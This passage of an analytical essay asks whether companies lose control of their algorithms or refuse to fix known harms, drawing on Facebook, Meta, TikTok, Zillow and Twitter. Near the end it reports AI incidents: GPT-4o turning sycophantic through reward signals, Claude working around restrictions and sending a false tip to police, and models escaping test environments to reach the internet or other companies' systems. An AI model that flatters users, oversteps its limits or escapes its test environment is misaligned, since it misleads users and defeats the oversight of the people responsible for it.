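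So a Houston head teacher who said he had no control over a score would have been right, and even the district could not easily correct one. But the district could have chosen not to dismiss teachers over scores it couldn't check. The teachers sued, and a court agreed that the district had violated their right to due process. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, because the district told teachers they were losing their jobs for being ineffective when the scores were poor evidence of that.

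A support worker who says "I can't change it" may therefore be telling the truth, while an executive who says it may be making an excuse. Where both are true, middle managers have lost power to their superiors, which supports the owner-power reading.

### Telling an excuse from a true report

A result that the company didn't want is weak evidence either way. In *Fissures in Algorithmic Power*, Ferrari and Graham use "fissures" to mean moments when algorithms do not govern as intended because workers manipulate, subvert or disrupt them. They conclude that the power of such systems is only ever partial, which describes the kind of power they have but not how often they fail. Some Uber drivers, for example, tried to game surge pricing. In 2014, after a passenger accused a driver of cancelling a trip to wait for higher fares, Uber wrote to warn the driver that more complaints could lead to the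 loss of the account. Uber had noticed and was able to respond, even though the software had not governed as intended.

Comparing how quickly a company fixes different errors would be more useful. Suppose it takes two days to fix a fault that overpays drivers but six months to fix one that underpays them. If the two faults are about equally hard to find and repair, "we can't fix it" is an excuse. If both take six months, the company may really be struggling to fix them.

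Records from before anyone complained would also help. A design document or test result might show that managers knew a new setting would make drivers wait longer and approved it anyway, in which case the algorithm carried out their decision. If the company had lost control, its engineers would probably have looked for the cause, tried changes that didn't work and told their superiors so.

A company's statements to other audiences are weaker evidence but easier to get. Uber told the Californian court that it licensed software, but told investors that it focused on matching trips and prices to drivers. It also claims to have the data to settle disputes between passengers and drivers. If it trusts its records that much, it can hardly say it doesn't know what happened on a trip, although it might still be unable to explain why a model set a particular price.

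A claim to have lost control of a system can be true and still mislead people. Rubel and colleagues discuss a toy that learns its way around a home and knocks over a small child. The manufacturer might correctly say that nobody could have predicted what the toy would learn. But before putting the toy on sale, the manufacturer could have tested whether it could knock over a small child.

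## Knowing and refusing: what leaked platform documents show

Internal documents sometimes show whether a company could not stop a harm or decided not to, because they record what people there knew, what they proposed and who rejected it.

An owner cannot fix a harm when nobody knows its cause, or when the available remedies don't work or would cost more than the company can bear. If staff have a workable remedy and the owner turns it down, the owner is refusing to fix the harm and still has effective control, which supports the owner-power reading. Inability supports the loss-of-control reading, unless competitors make the remedy unaffordable.

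To show that a company refused to fix a harm, documents have to show that someone with the authority to order a change knew about the harm and rejected a specific fix proposed by staff, which had some evidence behind it and which the company could have carried out. To show that the company was unable to fix the harm, they would have to record things like failed repairs or measurements that the company needed but could not make. A researcher's angry message to a colleague is not enough to show either, because it only shows that the researcher knew.

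### Facebook's points for arguments

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. He said that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than such interactions, and that he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* shows from internal documents that the company also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

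The company measured its success in points. A like earned one point. A reaction (an emoji such as a heart or an angry face) earned five, as did a reshare without any text. A significant comment earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Two invented posts, with the multipliers left out, show what this rewarded:

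| | Points each | Photo of a new puppy | Post blaming one party for high rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 300 | 40 |
| Reactions | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| Score | | 300 + 100 + 150 = 550 | 40 + 150 + 1,200 = 1,390 |

The puppy post gets 325 responses and the rent post gets 110, but the rent post scores two and a half times as high. Most people have little to say about a puppy, while an argument can keep a few people replying all evening. An angry face also earned as many points as a heart.

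The change worked by commercial standards. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Posts from close friends and relatives also seemed more meaningful to users.

The complaints began the same year, when many users told Facebook in summer surveys that their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, e-mailed a Facebook official about a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care struggled. Peretti had an interest in the matter, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

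In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported similar complaints from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid them, but "ultimately 'you use what works'". Politicians may be glad to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, but this admission was unflattering and fitted the finding by Facebook's data scientists that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

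### The fix that Zuckerberg would not extend

The data scientists traced part of the problem to a term in the ranking score called "downstream MSI". It raised a post's position if the model predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Suppose Maria would barely glance at a rumour but might share it, and friends of her friends would then argue about it. The term would move the rumour up Maria's feed because of that predicted argument.

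Early tests suggested that reducing this term for civic and health posts limited the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, then gave Zuckerberg a proposal to extend it to other posts. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote to colleagues in April 2020. She added that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

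Stepanov's memo comes close to establishing that Zuckerberg refused to fix a harm he knew about. He controlled most of the company's voting shares, his staff had told him about the harm, and the fix was already running on part of the feed. The memo is her summary of the meeting, and the published account does not say how much engagement Facebook expected to lose. But a "material" loss can still be bearable, and Facebook's revenue that year was $86 billion.

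Zuckerberg's condition was also hard to meet because quarrels raised MSI. A fix that prevented them would tend to lower MSI even if it worked as intended.

Facebook partly changed course in August 2021, when it announced that it was gradually expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. This was similar to the fix Stepanov had proposed, but it applied only to politics. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. By then the company had faced heavy criticism over how people had used Facebook to organise protests before the attack on the US Capitol that January.

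### What Facebook did not understand

Facebook denied that it had put engagement ahead of safety. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That is surely true, but the company's own researchers had claimed only that the change made the platform angrier. *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users* (Ortutay, 2021) reports that the company also said it had invested $13 billion in safety and had over 40,000 people working on it, and that reporters were cherry-picking quotations to make complex issues look simple.

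There is better evidence against explaining the change by greed alone. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had hoped to bring people closer together, but that the platform was too complex for it to understand how the change might backfire. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that Facebook's teams had "never really figured out why metrics declined" before the change. The company had therefore redesigned the feed to address a decline it could not explain. After reading a batch of the documents, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin concluded in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that employees considered ranking too complex to measure properly what users found meaningful.

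Facebook was also bad at detecting harmful posts in much of the world. It could treat civic posts differently only if its software detected them, and in many countries the software missed a lot of them. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal note, gave these failures as a reason to test removing the downstream term from *all* posts in most of the countries that Facebook considered at greatest risk. The month-long test was to exclude the United States and compare this change with two other ways of slowing the spread of reshared posts.

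Facebook could not find many of the harmful posts, but it did not need to find any to remove the term from every post, which was part of the fix's appeal to staff. Limiting the fix to civic and health posts meant that it did least where the detectors were weakest, except in a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, where Facebook was already making wider changes.

Besides engagement, politics may have been a reason for Facebook to turn down a fix. According to an internal Facebook document, Public Policy staff usually reviewed significant changes to the algorithms, and political pressure had apparently led to exemptions from the misinformation rules. If politics did affect a ranking decision, that would be another reason Facebook refused to act, not evidence that it couldn't.

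Ignorance is a fair explanation for what Facebook did in January 2018, but it explains much less of what happened in April 2020, after two years of surveys, complaints and experiments. Ortutay's article contains both readings, first describing a company that is losing control of its product and soon afterwards giving Zuckerberg final responsibility. He clearly wanted to stop young people from losing interest in Facebook, and he failed. But that was a failure to control the public's tastes, and he could still decide what the feed rewarded.

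### Documents from the youth-harm lawsuits

A larger set of internal documents has come from lawsuits in the United States, in which school districts accuse Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), TikTok, Snap and YouTube of harming children through the design of their products. The districts' lawyers quote hundreds of these documents, along with sworn testimony, in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that they filed in a federal court in California. It presents one side's case, though the companies hold the originals and can answer in court. Five of its examples include both a proposed fix and a refusal:

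| Proposed fix | What staff knew | Who declined | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide like counts on Instagram (2020) | Tests reduced how often users compared likes | Meta's leadership; Zuckerberg was "unconvinced" | Ad revenue fell by 1% and time spent by 0.29% |
| Keep a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery (2020) | Most of 18 outside experts recommended a ban | Zuckerberg | Growth and competition were among the main considerations |
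| Make teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default (2020) | It would prevent 5.4 million unwanted direct-message interactions a day | Meta's leadership | The growth team expected 2.2% fewer daily teenage users in five years |
| Hire 24 more people to work on well-being (2019) | 3.1% of US Facebook users had severe trouble controlling their use | Adam Mosseri, head of Instagram; Zuckerberg did not reply | Mosseri did not expect Instagram to pay for it "any time soon" |
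| Set a TikTok screen-time limit that users could not bypass | Minors lacked the self-control to manage their own screen time | TikTok; the brief names no individual | Less time in the app meant fewer advertisements |

Meta's clearest refusal was over the filters. It had temporarily banned them in October 2019, so it clearly could. In May 2020 Zuckerberg let people create and share them again, as long as Meta did not promote them in its gallery of effects. A senior executive wrote to him, "I don't think it's the right call given the risks." The executive had two teenage daughters, one of whom had been in hospital partly because of body dysmorphia. Nobody in the quoted exchanges argued that a ban was impossible.

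Hiding like counts would have done Meta little harm, although the benefit may also have been small. The brief reports a "statistically significant" reduction in social comparison, so the effect was probably real, but that phrase doesn't indicate its size. Meta made the feature optional in 2021, and 0.72% of users turned it on. Meta also made Take a Break, a reminder to stop after 20 minutes, optional, and 0.45% of users adopted it. Staff could not test a version that was on by default, because leadership worried that withdrawing it later would look bad. Meta could therefore say that it offered these tools, while its own research showed that most people never change their settings.

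In August 2020 Meta's policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching the private accounts immediately, and only the growth team objected. Meta launched a limited version in March 2021, for new users under 16, and announced that adults could no longer message teenagers who did not follow them. In February 2022, staff found that half of all message requests to teenagers still came from adults. One reason was that the block did not apply to people whose age Meta's software could not predict.

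So Meta first refused the fix, then agreed to part of it but could not make it work properly. The districts argue that Meta was also responsible for this failure, since it had decided against checking users' identity documents, partly because of the possible effect on revenue. If they are right, an owner can reject a means of control and later truthfully say that it lacks control. Meta extended private accounts to all teenagers at the end of 2024.

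TikTok's age checks raise the same issue. Its American app asked users for their date of birth, which staff knew children could easily falsify. TikTok also had software that estimated ages more accurately, and used it to recommend videos and target advertisements, but not to remove American children under 13. Its Chinese sister app, Douyin, which had the same owner and nearly the same features, used an age model to apply protections for minors. One executive, whose name is blacked out in the public version, argued against removing all users under 13 because TikTok would lose too many people. In 2024, when the company faced a possible ban in the United States, it deleted more than 21 million underage accounts in three months.

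### Choosing not to find out

An owner can also avoid a decision by not finding out how bad a problem is. In late 2019 Meta designed Project Mercury, an experiment that would ask randomly chosen people to give up Facebook and Instagram for a month. In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta halted the project, saying that negative press coverage had biased the participants' answers.

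The objection was reasonable, since participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better. But Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, questioned whether press coverage could explain the whole effect, and Meta had the money to design a better study. By stopping instead, it gave up some of its ability to notice harm, and that ability is part of effective control.

Other passages in the brief fit the loss-of-control reading, probably unintentionally. One employee wrote that a ranking team's system consistently showed suicide and self-injury content to teenagers "and nobody has noticed". Meta released more than 100 product changes in the first half of 2021 while it was building up Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, and 17 of them made safety measures worse. A former employee testified that Meta had not tested how such changes would affect one another and saw only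 later that their effects had accumulated.

Meta's ranking system also scored each post separately, so it could fill a teenage girl's page with dieting tips even though no single tip broke a rule. Staff noted that Instagram had no software for detecting such combinations. They knew, however, that companies such as Baidu and Alibaba had successfully used methods that rank a whole list of items together. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that her area had too few resources to move as fast as she wanted. These examples show that Meta lacked understanding but could have learned more by spending more.

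The published quotations from Snap and YouTube are less informative. RNZ (2025) reported that Snapchat executives once acknowledged that for users with "the Snapchat addiction", the app "dominates their life". According to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial*, YouTube documents described how people who watch videos for a quick lift in mood can become addicted. Both companies evidently knew of a risk, but the quotations don't show anyone proposing a remedy or rejecting one, so they don't establish a refusal.

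### The companies' answers in court

The companies have argued that they owed the school districts no duty, that the harms were unforeseeable, and that federal law protects them. That law, Section 230, generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so Meta says that any harm came from the content and not from the design of its platforms. The companies also point out that the districts already had to deal with poverty, racism and violence.

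Their point about other causes is serious. Much of Meta's research relied on asking people how they felt, and a teenager who blames Instagram for feeling worse may be mistaken. That matters a great deal for estimating the harm, but less for deciding who had control. If executives believed that a change would reduce a harm and rejected it to protect growth, they made a choice, even if the harm turns out to be smaller than they thought.

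The claim that nobody could have foreseen the harms is harder to accept from Meta, because its own staff repeatedly warned about them. The claim is also close to the loss-of-control reading, which a company in court has an obvious reason to favour.

The *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (February 2026) allowed the case of Breathitt County, a Kentucky school district, to go forward. At this stage a judge must interpret disputed evidence in favour of the side opposing the motion, and may not decide which witnesses to believe. The court therefore ruled that a jury should hear the evidence, but did not confirm the districts' account.

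### What selected documents can establish

People with a purpose chose nearly all of this material. The former Facebook employee Frances Haugen took more than 1,300 documents, now known as the Facebook Papers, and shared them with Congress and the press in 2021. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, published some of them in batches after outside experts helped remove private details. In the lawsuits, lawyers select the passages that help their clients. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California still keeps part of the record secret, although its docket shows that more Meta exhibits became partly public in March 2026.

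A selection like this can prove that something happened, but not how often. If Stepanov's memo is genuine and accurate, Zuckerberg put a condition on a safety fix in April 2020. If Facebook adopted another 50 fixes without argument, they would have left few dramatic messages to leak. The Facebook Papers do include some less damning files, such as those describing a test that reduced the influence of angry reactions and a plan to stop counting bullying comments as meaningful interactions.

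The lawyers' use of numbers also needs checking. The brief multiplies Instagram's 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day by 365 and concludes that Meta's delay allowed 1.9 billion such interactions "between adults and minors". But the brief first describes the 5.4 million only as unwanted interactions, so some could have been between teenagers.

Campaigners sometimes claim more than the documents show. Tech Oversight Project's *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026) describes the files as "smoking-gun evidence" that all four companies purposely designed their products to addict children. The brief contains good evidence that Meta and TikTok executives wanted teenagers to spend more time on the apps, heard from staff that some teenagers could not stop, and turned down remedies. They could have done all this without wanting anyone to be addicted.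 The widely quoted line "IG [Instagram] is a drug" comes from a chat between researchers, one of whom complained that Mosseri did not want to hear about it.

Leaks are also a poor guide to how often companies refuse to act on known harms compared with how often they really lose control. Whistleblowers can't leak memos about a harm that nobody at the company has noticed. Lawyers trying to prove negligence look for evidence that a company knew about a harm, and have little use for evidence that it didn't understand what was happening. So even if most harmful effects of ranking systems came from things nobody understood, the public record would still consist largely of warnings that executives ignored.

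The companies could correct much of this bias, because they have the complete files. Meta, for instance, could publish its estimate of how much engagement it would have lost by removing the downstream term everywhere. If the loss would have ruined the company, Zuckerberg had much less choice about keeping the term than Stepanov's memo suggests.

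## When companies failed to foresee or steer their own systems

Leaked memos reveal little about harms that nobody noticed, so the loss-of-control reading needs other evidence, from cases where software surprised the company running it.

### Foreseeing, noticing and correcting

A company can fail to foresee what its system will do, notice what it is doing, or correct it. These failures often occur together, but they affect control differently.

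A company that fails to foresee what its system will do does not necessarily lose effective control, because it can still correct the problem once it notices it.

Failing to notice a problem is more serious. A few days of this is an ordinary delay, but if it lasts for years, the owner's ability to correct the system is only nominal, and the people affected are no better off than if the owner lacked it. The acceptable delay depends on how fast the damage builds up and whether anyone can undo it.

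An owner has lost control of part of a system if they know about a fault there but cannot fix or stop it without giving up too much. Choosing not to make a feasible fix is a refusal rather than a loss of control, as when Mark Zuckerberg would not extend a fix to more of Facebook's feed. So a fault suggests lost control only if the owner could not correct it or went a long time without noticing it.

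### Zillow's houses

The American property website Zillow began buying houses in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers. Its software and pricing analysts estimated what a house would sell for some months later, and Zillow used the estimate to make the owner an offer. It renovated the houses it bought and put them back on the market. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021).

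Zillow Group (2021) had paid too much for its houses and reduced their stated value by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for every home it had bought that quarter. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, and announced that it would close its home-buying service and cut about a quarter of its staff. Rich Barton, the chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices, which he said was far greater than the company had expected.

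Forecasting errors can ruin a company that buys houses, even if the errors cancel out on average. Suppose two houses are each worth $300,000, and the company's software values one at $280,000 and the other at $320,000, so its average estimate is right. The owner of the undervalued house will probably refuse the offer, while the other owner accepts, so the company buys only the overvalued house and loses $20,000.

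Reporters and investors have given a different explanation, in which managers raised the offers themselves. Parker and Putzier (2021), in the Wall Street Journal's *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, describe a tense meeting that spring. Zillow was making more money than expected, but it was buying too few homes to meet its annual target and falling behind its rival Opendoor. A senior vice-president called the situation "code red". The company then started Project Ketchup, a buying drive meant to help it catch up. People familiar with the plan said it involved offering well above what the algorithm and the analysts considered market value.

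Investors who sued Zillow make a similar claim. *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) summarizes their allegation that the project added systematic "overlays" to Zillow's house pricing. An employee quoted by Inman (2021) said that 74% of the homeowners who asked for an offer were selling to Zillow, when executives wanted 50% to 60%, and that "no one pumped the brakes." A high acceptance rate is an early sign that a buyer is paying too much, so Zillow had a warning long before it tried to resell the houses. No trial has tested the investors' claims, and Zillow has taken its challenge to the class action to the US Supreme Court (*Zillow Group v. Jaeger*, 2026).

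Both explanations could be partly true, since uncertain forecasts are more dangerous to a company that deliberately bids high. If Barton is right, the software failed in a way that Zillow had not foreseen, but if the investors are right, managers were in control and made a bad decision when they overrode software that would have bought fewer houses.

In either case, Zillow could stop. It paused new purchases about two weeks before announcing the closure, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. But it could not cancel every purchase it had already agreed to, and most of the further losses it expected were on homes it had not yet finished buying.

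### Faults in two social feeds

Zillow's mistake appeared in its accounts within months, but a social media company can run a feed for years without seeing how the feed affects politics, because the effect isn't visible on any one user's screen.

Twitter could find out only because it had kept a control group. When it introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, it left a random group of users with a chronological one, and this group later included nearly two million daily active accounts. Its researchers used these accounts to calculate how much the algorithm amplified each party:

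amplification = (reach in the algorithmic feed ÷ reach in the chronological feed) − 1

If a party's tweets reach 2% of users with the algorithmic feed and 1% of the control group, the amplification is 100%. According to The Conversation, the researchers counted a tweet as seen when at least half of it was on the screen for at least half a second.

In October 2021 Twitter published the results for elected politicians in seven countries. In every country but Germany, the feed amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, it amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. Twitter said it did not know why. The ranking model had learned from users' behaviour, so it contained no rule favouring conservatives that an engineer could find and delete. Right-wing politicians might have written posts that drew more replies, or their supporters might have used Twitter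 differently.

Twitter had therefore run the feed for about five years before telling the public of a political effect that it could not explain. This long failure to notice is the best evidence for the loss-of-control reading among the older cases. But Twitter could still have applied a blunt remedy by giving everyone the chronological feed, which users could already choose. This would probably have cost it some business, because Gauthier and colleagues later found that people used X more with the algorithmic feed. Twitter announced no correction, and it is unclear whether it wanted one.

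Facebook lowers the ranking of posts that its outside fact-checkers have found misleading. In October 2021, its engineers saw a surge of such posts in the News Feed. The system was promoting some of the posts it should have suppressed, which increased their views by as much as 30% worldwide, according to The Verge's *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media*. The engineers wanted to correct the fault but could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. The public learned of it on 31 March from a leaked internal report.

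Gizmodo reports that the bug dated from 2019 but did no noticeable harm until late 2021. This may be why the engineers couldn't fix the problem by undoing their latest change, as a company can when a new release goes wrong.

Meta said it had detected the problem on five occasions and that the effects were small and temporary. According to TechHQ, a spokesman told reporters The Verge had "vastly overstated" the bug. These accounts may be compatible, because a large percentage rise in views of a few posts can have little effect on the feed as a whole.

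Carpenter (2022) drew a much broader conclusion in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*. The fault shows that for about five months Facebook could not reliably control one safety measure, but the company could still have controlled the feed by removing the flagged posts altogether or switching to a simpler ranking. Those remedies would have had drawbacks, and the leaked report, as published, does not show whether anyone considered them.

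### Chatbots that changed overnight

Users notice much sooner when a chatbot goes wrong, because they can read its answers. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints that it had supported delusions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this probably happened. In part of its training, a chatbot writes answers, the company scores them using several "reward signals", and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

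An invented example shows how a small change in the scoring can have this effect. Somebody asks about a bad business plan, and the model might give either of two answers:

| | Main signal | Thumbs-up signal | Total if thumbs count 0.2 | Total if thumbs count 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 1.2 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 1.4 |

An AI system can become more flattering without anyone intending it if people like flattery and their approval counts for more than before.

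OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and a few expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off. But the company had no test for flattery that it ran before every release, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

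Elon Musk had complained that Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, relied too much on left-leaning sources. On 8 July 2025, after a change to the chatbot's instructions, Grok's account on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI stopped it from posting text that afternoon.

In its apology four days later, xAI said that the faulty instructions had been live for 16 hours and that the underlying model was not to blame. Grok was instructed not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. When users wrote extremist posts, Grok replied with extremist posts of its own. The instructions were in plain English and anyone at xAI could have read them, yet the company apparently failed to predict their combined effect.

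Grok had already surprised xAI in May 2025, when it raised the subject of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions. The July episode seems to have done xAI little harm. Within a week the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million.

In a scandal that began in late December 2025, X users asked Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs, and Grok posted the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. On 9 January 2026 X limited image requests to paying users, and the following week it said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened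 an investigation.

xAI could very likely have foreseen this, because apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years and the company had marketed a "spicy" setting for its own image tool. It was also able to restrict the feature within days once governments became involved. The case looks more like a failure to take precautions than a loss of control.

### Claude on real websites

When a model acts on websites during a test, there may be no user to complain. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unwanted action by the company's model Claude. Some involved websites run by American government agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in most cases Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

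Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting it might know something about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

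No investigator acted on the tip, because the website had marked it as spam. This supports Anthropic's description of the known cases as having had minimal real-world impact. But the spam filter belonged to the police, so the lack of harm is evidence that Anthropic was lucky more than that it controlled its system.

After finding the false tip, Anthropic shut down the testing process and added a check for future tests. It also turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing. Changing the model's tendencies is harder, and the company said only that it was modifying Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely.

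### How long correction took

The cases differ widely in how long the companies took to notice their mistakes and whom the mistakes harmed. In this table, the time to notice starts when a fault first had visible effects, where that date is known.

| Case | Time to notice | Time from noticing to correction | Who bore the harm | Cost to the owner | What prompted the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
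| Zillow's overpayments | Unclear, probably months | Purchases paused two weeks before the closure; several quarters to wind down | Owners and staff | $304 million, with up to $265 million more expected | The company's own losses |
| Twitter's political tilt | Up to five years | No announced correction | Politicians whom the feed amplified less | Little | No correction |
| Facebook's ranking fault | Probably days or weeks | About five months | Users | Little, according to Meta | The engineers' own monitoring |
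| GPT-4o's flattery | Two to three days | Hours for a partial fix, about two days for a full one | Users | Embarrassment and a withdrawn update | Complaints and internal signals |
| Grok's extremist posts | Less than 16 hours | Hours | Jewish people and other targets | An apology, but no lost Pentagon contract | Posts that anyone could see |
| Grok's sexualised images | Probably days | About two weeks, in stages | Women and children in the photographs | Investigations and national bans | Publicity and governments |
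| Claude's false tip | 72 days | Apparently soon after discovery | Police; potentially a victim's family | Criticism and interrupted testing | An internal review |

How quickly a company notices a fault in its own system seems to depend more on how soon somebody can see the result than on whether the fault costs the company money. Zillow was losing its own money, yet it was slower to notice than OpenAI and xAI, whose systems were mostly harming other people. Anyone could take a screenshot of Grok's posts, while Zillow needed months to learn what a house would sell for, and Twitter needed a control group to see its system's effects.

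Some faults are hard to recognise even when customers complain. Anthropic has described a bug, introduced on 26 March 2026, that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning and made the model seem forgetful. The company fixed it on 10 April. Several unrelated changes were affecting different groups of customers at the time, and together they looked like a general decline.

Whether a company corrects a system at all seems to depend more on who is harmed. Zillow closed a business that was losing the company money. Twitter published a finding about harm to other people but left the feed running, and X restricted Grok's images only after a public scandal. Facebook is an exception. Its engineers worked for months on a fault that mostly affected users and fixed it before the public knew about it. This is only a rough pattern, drawn from seven cases.

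### Whether quick corrections prove control

Supporters of the owner-power reading can point out that Facebook is the only one of these companies known to have spent more than a few weeks trying and failing to correct a fault. OpenAI restored an earlier model, xAI silenced an account and Anthropic cut off internet access. Each decision took effect quickly, and nothing suggests that the software resisted. A company that can do this doesn't need to understand every answer its model gives. Similarly, a drug company can withdraw a medicine because of an unexpected side effect before anyone has worked out the chemistry.

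The reply is that these companies kept being surprised. OpenAI had tests, expert reviewers and a trial with real users, and released the flattering model anyway. xAI had trouble with Grok's instructions twice in three months. They controlled their systems by correcting them afterwards, which works only as long as somebody notices in time and the damage is reversible. The amount of harm done before a correction is roughly:

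harm = harm per day × (days to notice + days to correct) 

A short delay can therefore matter more than a long one. Claude's false tip went unnoticed for 72 days and did almost no damage, whereas a few days of bad advice from ChatGPT reached a very large number of people. OpenAI could restore the old model, but it could not take back advice people had already followed. Similarly, Zillow could not get out of every contract, and X could not recover images people had saved.

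I would be going too far to infer from this that the owners had already lost control.

 

In most of these cases, somebody could stop the system before the damage became very large. But the argument for control is strongest for systems whose output a company can withdraw, such as a ranking or a chatbot's personality. It is weaker for software that buys houses or submits forms, because switching it off does not reverse what it has already done. An owner who cannot foresee such software's mistakes needs limits set in advance, like a cap on daily purchases or a person who approves each form.

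### Cases that never become public

These seven cases are a biased sample. Zillow had to report its losses because it was a listed company, a leak exposed Facebook's fault, and Grok's mistakes were public. A fault that harms people slightly, slowly and in private would probably not appear on a list like this. Because most known cases are ones that somebody noticed, they make companies look better at noticing faults than they are.

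Companies may also find problems only when they have a reason to search. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Fortune (2026) reports that this prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs, in which it found three incidents of Claude reaching the open internet. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find them.

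The sample is biased in the other direction too. Faults that testers catch before release usually don't make the news, so public cases make surprises look more common than they are. Differences in openness also distort comparisons between companies. Anthropic says it is trying to publish reports on its models' behaviour more often, so its list of known incidents could grow even if Claude's behaviour improves.

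## From written rules to learned models, and what engineers still understand

Companies are more likely to be surprised by software they understand poorly, but there is more than one way to understand a ranking system. A critic who says nobody understands the algorithm any more and an engineer who says she understands it perfectly well may both be right, because they mean different things by "understand".

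### Four levels of understanding

| Level | What someone at this level can explain | Usual way to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system tries to maximise | Reading the weights, or asking whoever set them |
| Code | Which steps turn the data into a feed | Reading the program |
| Single item | Why this post came above that one on this person's screen | Inspecting the model and re-running it, with partial success |
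| Effects | What the feed does to the people who read it and write for it | Experiments and surveys |

People can reach one level of understanding without the others. In 2021, Twitter's researchers knew what their feed was meant to maximise, could read its code and had measured its tilt towards right-wing politicians, but could not explain it. A company can also know from a good experiment that a change makes people log in more often, without knowing why a particular person saw a particular post.

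Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) traced the opacity of spam filters, search engines and credit scores to secrecy, people's lack of technical training and the nature of learned models, the same three sources that Kellogg and colleagues described in workplace software. Burrell illustrated the third with a program that reads handwritten digits. A person might recognise a 9 by the loop on top of a stick, but the program does not divide the task into steps like that, and searching its internal numbers will not reveal a loop detector.

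Secrecy shuts out users, couriers and researchers, but not the owner. Most owners lack the training to understand the algorithm, though they can hire people who have it, and then depend on what those people choose to tell them. Only the opacity of learned models affects the engineers as well. When a company calls its algorithm a black box, it matters which kind of opacity it means, because publishing the code would end the secrecy but do almost nothing to make a learned model easier to understand.

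### Why Google kept rules it could repair

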